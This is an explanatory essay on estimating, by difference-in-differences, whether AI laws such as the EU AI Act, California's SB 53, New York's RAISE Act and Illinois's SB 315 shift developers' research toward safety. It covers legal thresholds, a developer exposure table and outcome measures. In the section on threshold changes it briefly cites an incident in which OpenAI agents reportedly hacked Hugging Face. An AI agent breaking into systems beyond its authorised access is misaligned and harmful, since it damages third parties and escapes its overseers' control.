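# Using unequal exposure to AI regulation to estimate whether mandates shift research toward safety

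## The question and the method in brief

Several governments now place legal duties, or mandates, on companies that develop artificial intelligence. A developer may have to publish a document on how it limits severe risks, test a model, or report incidents. Mandates often bind only some developers, depending on their size, the computing power behind their models, or where they do business. Social scientists have a standard method for using this unevenness to estimate a law's effect, called difference-in-differences. It takes the change among bound developers from before the law to after it, and subtracts the change among unbound developers over the same period.

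The main question is whether mandates raise safety output, meaning what a developer produces on AI safety, such as papers, evaluations or staff time. A related question is whether they change research direction, meaning how a developer divides its research between safety and capabilities (making models able to do more). A developer that doubles its safety papers while doubling everything else has raised its safety output without changing its research direction.

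### Why the answer matters

If mandates raise safety output, lawmakers can use them to change which AI research gets done first. Companies' own choices leave gaps. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% concerned better use of human feedback in training, and 24% concerned mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand. Only one involved building small demonstrations of AI deception to test remedies on, and none dealt with risks from AI systems interacting with each other. The count excludes unpublished work and is more than two years old.

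Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives for companies to do safety research: reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the resulting product. Of these, a legislature directly controls only regulation. For the areas they expected companies to keep neglecting, they suggested funding or effort from government, philanthropists and academia. An effective mandate would be another option.

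Theory and analogy don't settle whether a mandate would shift research towards safety or away from it. A developer might meet a new duty with paperwork and take the staff time for it out of research. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled the strategic choices of companies that create general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it, and argued that weak safety rules can backfire. Environmental policy offers a more encouraging precedent. Tomić and Dragičević (2026) recount in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* that carbon pricing moved patenting from combustion towards clean technologies.

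How long lawmakers should wait for this kind of evidence is disputed. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of proof delays the rules that would produce the evidence. They point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used calls for more research to hold off regulation. The warning applies especially to difference-in-differences, because nobody can run such a study until a law binds somebody. The method can therefore help legislators revise or extend mandates, but it would not be sensible to require its results before passing the first one.

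### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

Comparing the number of safety papers a developer publishes before and after a law binds it would not isolate the law's effect, because safety research is growing across the whole field. Two counts show steep growth, though their levels differ because they use different definitions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 AI safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of papers accepted at the venues it covered, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. *Brainrot* (2026), which used a keyword search of leading AI venues, found roughly 600 safety papers (9%) in 2022 and over 2,000 (12%) in 2025.

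A developer whose safety output grew only as fast as the second count would have more than tripled its safety papers in three years, with or without a law. Measuring safety papers as a share of all papers doesn't solve this problem, because that share has also been rising.

A before-and-after comparison assumes that average output would have stayed the same without the law. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) call this assumption time invariance in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a guide for practitioners. The assumption is plainly false for AI safety research in the 2020s.

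Comparing bound and unbound developers only after the law takes effect does not work either, because the developers it binds may well have published more safety research all along.

### An invented example

Suppose a law binds ten developers and leaves thirty unbound. The figures are average safety papers per developer per year.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bound developers | 20 | 32 | +12 |
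| Thirty unbound developers | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Gap between them | 10 | 18 | +8 |

Comparing bound developers before and after the law gives an estimated effect of 12 papers per developer a year. Comparing bound with unbound developers after the law gives 18. Difference-in-differences uses the 4 papers that unbound developers added to estimate what bound developers would have added anyway, which leaves an effect of 12 − 4 = 8. By this estimate, bound developers would have published 24 papers each without the law instead of 32, a difference of 80 papers a year across ten developers.

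Baker and colleagues trace the method to Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s and John Snow in 1855, and call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. They illustrate it with Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which some states expanded in 2014 and others did not. Between 2013 and 2014, deaths among adults aged 20 to 64 rose by 3.7 per 100,000 in the expanding states and by 6.3 in the others. The difference, −2.6 deaths per 100,000, is the estimated effect of the expansion.

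That figure weights each county by its adult population, so it describes the average adult. Counting every county equally gives an estimate of 0.1, which is also valid but describes the average county. Researchers studying AI developers face the same choice, because an average over developers could differ a lot from an average over their research staff. The invented example counts every developer equally.

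### What the estimate measures, and when

The 8 papers are an estimate of the average effect on bound developers. Defining it takes a little notation, which here follows Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in their review *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*. Let $D_i = 1$ if developer $i$ is bound and $D_i = 0$ if it is unbound. Let $t = 1$ be the period before the law and $t = 2$ the period after. Each developer has two potential outcomes in each period: $Y_{i,t}(1)$, its safety output if the law comes to bind it, and $Y_{i,t}(0)$, its safety output if the law never does. Only one of them ever happens. The average effect on bound developers is

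$$\tau = E[\,Y_{i,2}(1) - Y_{i,2}(0) \mid D_i = 1\,].$$

In the example the average of $Y_{i,2}(1)$ for bound developers is 32, which anyone can count. The average of $Y_{i,2}(0)$ for the same developers is what they would have published in a world without the law, which nobody can observe. Three assumptions fill the hole:

- **Parallel trends.** Without the law, bound and unbound developers would have changed by the same average amount: $E[Y_{i,2}(0) - Y_{i,1}(0) \mid D_i = 1] = E[Y_{i,2}(0) - Y_{i,1}(0) \mid D_i = 0]$.
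- **No anticipation.** The coming law had no effect on bound developers before it arrived: $Y_{i,1}(1) = Y_{i,1}(0)$ whenever $D_i = 1$.
- **No spillovers.** A developer's output depends only on whether the law binds that developer, so what unbound developers publish is what they would have published with no law at all. The notation already takes this for granted, since it gives a developer no outcome that varies with the status of its rivals.

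Start from the quantity in the table, the difference of the two changes:

$$\big(E[Y_{i,2} \mid D_i{=}1] - E[Y_{i,1} \mid D_i{=}1]\big) - \big(E[Y_{i,2} \mid D_i{=}0] - E[Y_{i,1} \mid D_i{=}0]\big).$$

No anticipation and no spillovers allow a potential outcome in place of each observed one:

$$\big(E[Y_{i,2}(1) \mid D_i{=}1] - E[Y_{i,1}(0) \mid D_i{=}1]\big) - \big(E[Y_{i,2}(0) \mid D_i{=}0] - E[Y_{i,1}(0) \mid D_i{=}0]\big).$$

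By parallel trends, the second bracket equals the same expression for bound developers:

$$\big(E[Y_{i,2}(1) \mid D_i{=}1] - E[Y_{i,1}(0) \mid D_i{=}1]\big) - \big(E[Y_{i,2}(0) \mid D_i{=}1] - E[Y_{i,1}(0) \mid D_i{=}1]\big).$$

The two $Y_{i,1}(0)$ terms cancel, and what remains is $E[Y_{i,2}(1) - Y_{i,2}(0) \mid D_i = 1]$, which is $\tau$.

The groups do not have to start out alike. Bound developers published twice as much as unbound ones before the law, but a constant gap drops out of the calculation. The result is an estimate of the law's effect on bound developers, not of the effect it would have on the other thirty.

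### Reading an event-study plot

With several years of data, researchers usually draw an event-study plot, which graphs the gap between bound and unbound developers in each period before and after the mandate. They set the gap in the last period before the mandate to zero and measure the gap in every other period against it. A vertical bar through each point shows its statistical uncertainty.

Suppose that in the example the gap was 10 papers in each of the four years before the law, and then 14, 18 and 22 in the three years after. The plot would show 0, 0, 0, 0 before the law and 4, 8, 12 after it. Values near zero before the law mean that the groups moved together while neither was under it, which gives some support to the parallel trends assumption. The values after the law are the estimated effects for each year, and they average 8. If the plot instead showed −6, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4, 6, the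 gap would have been widening by two papers a year both before and after the law, and the plot would give no evidence that the law had an effect.

Similar trends before the law are weaker evidence than they look. Parallel trends is an assumption about what would have happened in the later period without the law, so earlier data can't test it directly. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from the literature. Boys and girls grow at about the same pace until 13, when boys have their bar mitzvahs, and then their heights diverge, but this doesn't show that bar mitzvahs make boys taller.

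Noise is the other problem. Roth and colleagues consider a case in which the law has no true effect, there is a steady drift between the groups, and the estimates are equally noisy before and after the law. In that case, a drift that the check on earlier years would detect half the time also produces a false effect half the time.

The Medicaid data show that a plot can look clean and still be weak evidence of parallel trends. None of the points before 2014 differs significantly from zero, yet they average about 2.3 deaths per 100,000, larger in size than all but one of the estimated effects after 2014. Baker and colleagues recommend that researchers stop judging such plots by eye and instead state how large a departure from parallel trends they will allow. When they allow one as large as the biggest year-to-year departure before 2014, the range for the effect in 2014 runs from −11.1 to 5.1.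 Their data cover 2,200 counties, while the invented example has forty developers, and the real number of developers bound by a mandate may be smaller still.

### Why AI law strains all three assumptions

The parallel trends assumption is doubtful because AI laws apply to developers based on traits that also affect how fast their research grows. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the companies that can afford such training are among the largest in the field. Large companies may expand their safety teams faster than small ones for reasons unrelated to the law.

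The estimate also depends on whether growth is measured in papers or as a percentage. In the example, unbound developers' output grew by 4 papers, or 40%. If bound developers' output would also have grown by 40% without the law, it would have reached 28 papers, and the law's effect is 4 papers, half the earlier figure. Both calculations use the same four averages, so those averages can't be used to choose between them.

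Anticipation is likely because AI laws take years to take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Tomić and Dragičević found that patenting around EU rules changed over the years before adoption, with no sharp response when the rules entered into force. If bound developers in the example had already added 3 papers each because they saw the law coming, their "before" figure would otherwise have been 17, and the true effect would be 11.

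Spillovers are hard to avoid in a field where a few companies hire from the same pool and read each other's work. If unbound developers copy what bound ones publish, the law causes part of the increase in their safety research too, and the estimate will be too low. If bound developers hire safety researchers away from unbound ones, the estimate will be too high. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice also cover many of the same catastrophic risks, according to a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, so a developer not bound by one may be bound by the other.

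### How far anyone has got

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of the effect of an AI mandate on safety research, using difference-in-differences or any other method. The closest studies either measure a different outcome or lack a comparison group. Tomić and Dragičević compared the EU with the United States around three packages of rules, including the AI Act, but they counted patents rather than safety research.

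Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked at developers' behaviour more directly. They searched the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for explicit references to the Act, covering more than 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe a model, dataset or application), one million discussions and 73 million records of changes. They found just over 1,500 items, which mostly concerned who is responsible for compliance and seldom how to comply. The study is descriptive and has no comparison group of developers not bound by the Act. It would also miss developers who changed their research without mentioning the Act.

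Timing explains part of the gap. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' data end on 2 September 2026, one month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. A research programme that changed course in response would have had little time to produce a paper.

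## Deciding which developers each rule binds, and from when

Researchers running a difference-in-differences study need to know which developers a law binds and from what date. Four enacted laws can provide this information: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All four start with the amount of computation that goes into a single model, measured in arithmetic operations, and the three American laws add a test of the developer's revenue. Developers rarely publish their computing figures, so researchers must partly guess which ones each law binds.

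### The EU AI Act

The Act's rules on models bind the provider of a "general-purpose AI model". Article 3 defines this as a model with significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. That definition is too vague to sort developers by itself, so the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much computing power its training used.

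Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. These duties require little safety research, so it would be unsurprising if a study found that Article 53 had no effect on the number of safety papers.

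Article 55 is more relevant to whether mandates shift research toward safety. It applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has once its total training computation exceeds 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. The open-source exemption does not apply to these providers.

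A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it, and Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Researchers should use that list rather than outside estimates of computing power for any developer it covers.

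Article 2 exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, along with research and testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption depends on the activity, so a company keeps it for experiments it never releases, while a university may lose it by publishing a general-purpose model for anyone to use. Researchers therefore can't classify every nonprofit laboratory as exempt.

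The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into line. The later deadline applies only to those models, so developers that kept releasing new ones did not benefit from it for long. OpenAI, for example, had no grace period for GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025. It is less clear which deadline applies to upgrades. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 as an improved version of a model from May, and the Commission's guidelines treat further development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle. A study of developers could count each one as bound from the date it first put a clearly new model on the EU market after 2 August 2025.

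### Enforcement so far, and the Code of Practice

For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a provider solely for refusing a request for information.

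The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. If the threat of a fine is what changes behaviour, August 2026 is a better start date than August 2025, and a study should try both.

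*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a press report that in the autumn the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The incidents complicate a study because they might themselves explain any rise in safety work at the two companies in late 2026. The newsletter also described an open letter urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power. Until it can, the official record of which developers exceed the 10^25 threshold depends partly on what the companies report.

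Providers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere and some smaller companies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies can sign later, so researchers need to record when each company signed.

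The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply whether or not a developer signs the Code, so it would be a mistake to use signing to decide who is bound. Meta, which did not sign, has the same duties as OpenAI but has to show in some other way that it meets them. Companies also choose whether to sign, probably based partly on the safety work they already do, so a comparison of signatories with the rest would pick up that choice along with any effect of the law.

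### California, New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a "frontier developer" as one that trains, or has begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

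| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, per model | About 10^23 for basic duties; over 10^25 for systemic-risk duties | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Basic duties | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | Transparency report for each new frontier model, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Transparency report, incident reports | Transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
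| Heavier duties | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | As California, plus registration | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest main penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
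| Start | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

Writing a safety framework is the duty most likely to affect research. A large frontier developer must explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles risks from models it runs only internally. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must follow its framework or face a penalty. The statutes don't require it to run a research programme or publish papers, so any effect on research would have to come through the work needed to write and follow the framework.

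All three statutes reserve the penalties in the table for large frontier developers. A smaller developer with a 10^26 model and $400 million in revenue must still publish a transparency report, but the state's attorney general cannot seek the $1 million penalty if the developer fails to publish one. A study could reasonably count such a company as bound or unbound, and should report the result both ways.

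Start dates vary by state and, in Illinois, by requirement. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version applies from January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois law sets no later date for transparency and incident reports, so they start in January 2027, a year before the framework and the audit.

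New York and Illinois both require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, with a fine of $1,000 for each day of delay, and require the responsible office to publish a list of those that have filed. From 2027, these lists should make the researcher's job easier by providing an official public record of which developers accept that the law applies to them. California has no such list, but a framework published under SB 53 is also evidence that the developer accepts that the law applies to it.

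### What counts towards the threshold

None of the four laws adds up a developer's models. Each tests one model at a time, and a developer comes within the state laws as soon as one of its models is large enough. Write $C_m$ for the operations that go into model $m$, and $M_{i,t}$ for the models that developer $i$ has trained or begun to train by date $t$, counting the planned total for those still in training. The developer is then a frontier developer if

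$$\max_{m \in M_{i,t}} C_m > 10^{26}.$$

The rule would bind a developer with one model of 1.1 × 10^26 operations but not a developer with ten models of 5 × 10^25 operations each, even though the ten models together used five times the threshold.

The state laws include in a model's total the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning before release, the total is 9.5 × 10^25, just short of the 10^26 threshold. If the developer later adds another 10^25 to make an improved version, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and the improved version is a frontier model. If the developer instead trained a new model from scratch, the old model's operations would not count toward the new model's total.

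The EU's count is wider than the states' because the Act's recitals include computing power spent on generating synthetic training data, which the state definitions do not mention. A small model trained largely on a big model's output could therefore have a higher total under the EU Act than under California's law.

Companies that build on other companies' models are mostly outside the state laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host, license or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

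California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company seems to stay covered even if all its later models are smaller. Illinois uses the present tense, "trains", which leaves it unclear whether such a company stays covered there. The revenue test counts only the previous year's revenue, so a company can move in or out of the "large" group every January.

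### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning. That matters because the state laws count it too.

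Anthropic almost certainly remains a frontier developer, even if most of its models are under the compute threshold, because one model over it is enough. A commenter on the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that the company's Mythos and Fable models are over the line, and probably Opus 5.5, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are under it. This is consistent with a statement by the researcher Ethan Mollick, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that Anthropic told him in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model. If Nesov is right, Anthropic's status when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 may have depended on models that it had begun to train but not yet released. The statute counts such models, but nobody outside the company could have known that its status depended on them.

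SB 53 requires transparency reports only for new frontier models and incident reports only about frontier models, so it required neither for most of the Claude models released in 2026. If Anthropic published safety evaluations for those models, California's reporting rule did not compel them, and a study that credited every 2026 evaluation to SB 53 would overstate the law's effect. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 may have applied to many of the same models, though Anthropic said that in many cases it used considerably less than 10^26, and some could be under 10^25 too.

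Estimates of which developers are bound are also less reliable than they looked. In the invented example, the estimated effect was 12 − 4 = 8 papers. Suppose outsiders overestimated the computing power of two of the ten developers classed as bound, and the output of those two rose by only 4 papers each, like that of the other unbound developers. The average rise in the group classed as bound falls to 10.4 papers and the estimated effect to 6.4, though the law's real effect on the eight bound developers is still 8.

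The threshold may change. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that a rule based on 10^26 operations alone can miss capable models. He cited the incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which he said the threshold had left outside the rules. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June and expects it would affect Anthropic more than most competitors because Anthropic trains more efficiently. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. A study running past 2027 should classify each developer under the rule in force at the time.

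### An exposure table for thirteen developers

Where a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, outsiders can estimate the computing power. The usual approximation is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

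$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

That is about a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a thirtieth of the states' threshold. The same calculation gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, which is above the EU threshold but below the states'. Both models are old, and their developers have published less about the models they have trained since.

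The table sorts thirteen developers as of December 2026. "Yes" means the developer's scale or its own statements leave little doubt that the rule binds it. "Likely" and "doubtful" are judgements based on the size of the developer's known models and its resources, and new disclosures could overturn them. The three states share one column because their thresholds are the same. California's law is already in force, and the other two start in January 2027. "Reduced" means the open-source exemption probably removes part of Article 53.

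| Developer | Head office | EU Article 53 | EU Article 55 | California, New York, Illinois | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes | Yes, large | Which models exceed 10^26 |
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes | Yes, large | Which models exceed 10^26 |
| Google | US | Yes | Yes | Yes, large | Which models exceed 10^26 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | US | Yes | Yes | Yes, large | None of substance; SpaceX's revenue counts |
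| Meta | US | Yes | Yes | Likely, large | Size of its newest models |
| Microsoft | US | Yes | Likely | Doubtful; large if covered | Size of the models it trains itself |
| Amazon | US | Yes | Likely | Doubtful; large if covered | Size of its largest model |
| Mistral AI | France | Yes | Likely | Doubtful | Computing power and revenue |
| Alibaba | China | Yes | Likely | Doubtful; large if covered | Size of its closed models |
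| DeepSeek | China | Reduced | Doubtful | Doubtful | Size of models since V3 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Reduced | Doubtful | Doubtful | Computing power and licence terms |
| Allen Institute for AI | US | Reduced | No | No | None at the compute lines |
| ETH Zurich and EPFL | Switzerland | Reduced | No | No | Whether the research exemption applies |

The most certain entries are at the top of the table, for the companies that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names as the largest frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The bottom two rows are also firm. A study's result could depend on a guess about the developers in the middle, so a researcher should rerun the analysis with each doubtful case moved to the other group.

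### Why head office is a poor guide

In the table, American developers have every status from "yes" to "no". The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and Stan names OpenAI and Anthropic as in scope. The one practical difference for providers from outside the EU is that most have to appoint a representative inside it.

New York's law is similar. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the law could reach developers far outside the state. If a Chinese company released the weights of a 10^26 model and a bank ran a copy in Manhattan, the model would arguably be operating in New York even though the developer had done nothing there. It is unclear whether the state could enforce the law against a company with no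 assets or staff in the country. California's statute has no clause about place, so the courts would have to decide how far it reaches.

This rules out treating European developers as the bound group and American developers as the unbound group. Tomić and Dragičević compared the two regions in their study of patents, and that comparison could make sense for a rule about where companies do their work. But the AI Act's model rules bind both Mistral AI and OpenAI. If both responded equally, the estimated effect would be zero however much the law had achieved. Comparing Californian developers with those elsewhere fails for the same reason.

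How much a developer sells in the EU is a more promising geographical measure, since it captures degrees of exposure. It would distinguish Moonshot AI from Mistral AI better than a yes-or-no test would.

### The contrasts that remain

Most frontier developers come under several of these laws at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI have had EU duties since August 2025 and Californian ones since January 2026. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. Because these dates are five to seven months apart and research takes time to reach print, a rise in papers during 2026 could be a response to any of the first three changes.

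The EU's 10^25 threshold gives the largest usable contrast. It separates up to nine developers in the table that have, or probably have, Article 55 duties from those with only Article 53 duties. The comparison would therefore estimate the effect of adding Article 55 duties to Article 53 duties, which is acceptable because the Article 53 duties have little to do with safety research. A bigger difficulty is that the clear members of the second group are a nonprofit institute and two universities.

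The effect of SB 53 is harder to isolate, but the comparison is more interesting. Developers between 10^25 and 10^26 are subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties but not to California's. If Mistral AI, Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft all turn out to be in that range, they can serve as the unbound group for January 2026, compared with four or five bound developers that had the same EU duties throughout. The estimate would then measure what California added to the EU's rules, not what SB 53 would have done alone. The design fails if two of the four turn out to have passed 10^26.

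Kaplan's disclosure suggests a comparison within a single company. If Nesov's guess is right, Anthropic released models on both sides of the 10^26 line in 2026. SB 53 required transparency reports only for those above it. A researcher with the figures could test whether models above the line got more evaluations or outside testing than those below it, and whether that gap was larger than the one between large and small models before 2026. This works only for safety output tied to a particular model, which excludes papers and staff because they belong to the company as a whole. The same team may well write the reports for every model.

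New York and Illinois will add few new contrasts in January 2027, because their thresholds capture the same developers as California's. They will give those developers a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a duty to register. Illinois's audit requirement is a bigger change, but it will take effect for every large frontier developer at once in 2028. The closest comparison group would be frontier developers with revenue under $500 million, but none of the thirteen developers in the table is certain to be in it.

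## Choosing a measure of safety output

A study also needs an outcome to compare, and "safety output" could range from a document the law requires to a model that does less harm. The table ranks four kinds of outcome by how directly the law requires them.

| Outcome | Does the law demand it? | What a rise would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Required documents, such as safety frameworks | Yes | Developers are complying |
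| Evaluations that feed those documents | Largely | Developers are testing more, or reporting tests they already ran |
| Safety of released models | Only indirectly | The law is reducing risk |
| Other safety research, such as interpretability | No | The law has changed what developers study |

A rise in the number of required documents is weak evidence that safety research has increased. Suppose two of the ten bound developers in the invented example had a safety framework before the law, all ten have one after it, and no unbound developer ever writes one. Difference-in-differences gives a large effect of 0.8 frameworks per developer. The estimate would be the same whether each company hired twenty researchers to write its framework or asked a lawyer to adapt a competitor's.

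The best main outcome for testing whether mandates shift research toward safety is safety research that no law requires. Such research appears slowly and is only loosely connected to the legal duties, so a study could miss a real effect. It would help to report counts of documents and evaluations as well. If the number of documents rises while evaluations and research stay flat, developers probably met the duty with paperwork.

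### Output and direction

In the invented example, the law appeared to add 8 safety papers per developer a year. Whether it also changed research direction depends on how much else the developers published. Suppose total papers rose like this:

| Average per developer | Safety papers | All papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound developers | 20 → 32 | 200 → 320 | 10% → 10% |
| Unbound developers | 10 → 14 | 100 → 140 | 10% → 10% |
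| Difference-in-differences | +8 | +80 | 0 points |

Safety output rises, but research direction doesn't change. A safety law is unlikely to have caused the 80 extra papers of all kinds. Bound developers were probably growing faster for some other reason, in which case the law didn't cause the 8 extra safety papers either. If their total output had risen to only 256 papers, the safety share would have reached 12.5%, and the estimated effect on direction would be 2.5 percentage points.

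A share has its own weakness, which is that it can rise because a company hides its other research. Let $S$ be the number of safety projects a developer completes, $C$ the number of other projects, and $p$ and $q$ the fractions of each that it publishes. The published safety share is

$$\frac{pS}{pS + qC}.$$

If a developer completes 40 safety projects and 360 others, and publishes half of each, safety makes up 20 of its 200 published projects, or 10%. If it then publishes only a quarter of the others, the safety share rises to 20 of 110, or 18%, even though the research itself has not changed.

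Google DeepMind has probably withheld some of its research from publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* relays a Financial Times report in which current and former employees said the company had blocked or delayed papers, and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A rising share of safety papers among those the company publishes would therefore be weak evidence that its research had shifted toward safety.

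Staff time or computing power would be a better unit than papers, but developers rarely disclose how they divide either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a developer gives 50% of its computing power to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers, which makes safety about 9% of research computing. These figures are modeling assumptions. Until developers publish real figures, a study of whether research shifts toward safety has to rely on papers, and it should report the number of safety papers and the total number of papers as well as the share.

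### Safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so a law could raise scores considerably. The scores measure what companies commit to in writing, not whether they keep those commitments.

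Measuring a change requires at least two rounds of scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) mentions that SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the scores, updated its ratings in July 2026. The updated ratings could provide a measurement from after SB 53 took effect, if the criteria stayed the same.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If additions count as changes, that share falls to 48%. Neither figure is obviously the right one, since adding a promise to "consider" something hardly makes up for removing a promise to pause.

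Zhu also split the revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before that date and 72% after it. This before-and-after comparison covers only a handful of revisions, and Zhu draws no causal conclusion from it. The corpus can't yet support a difference-in-differences study of revisions either, because the traced developers that SB 53 is least likely to bind, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver, have only one traced revision each, and both finished theirs after the law took effect. A researcher could avoid this problem by counting the commitments in force on a given date instead of the changes between versions.

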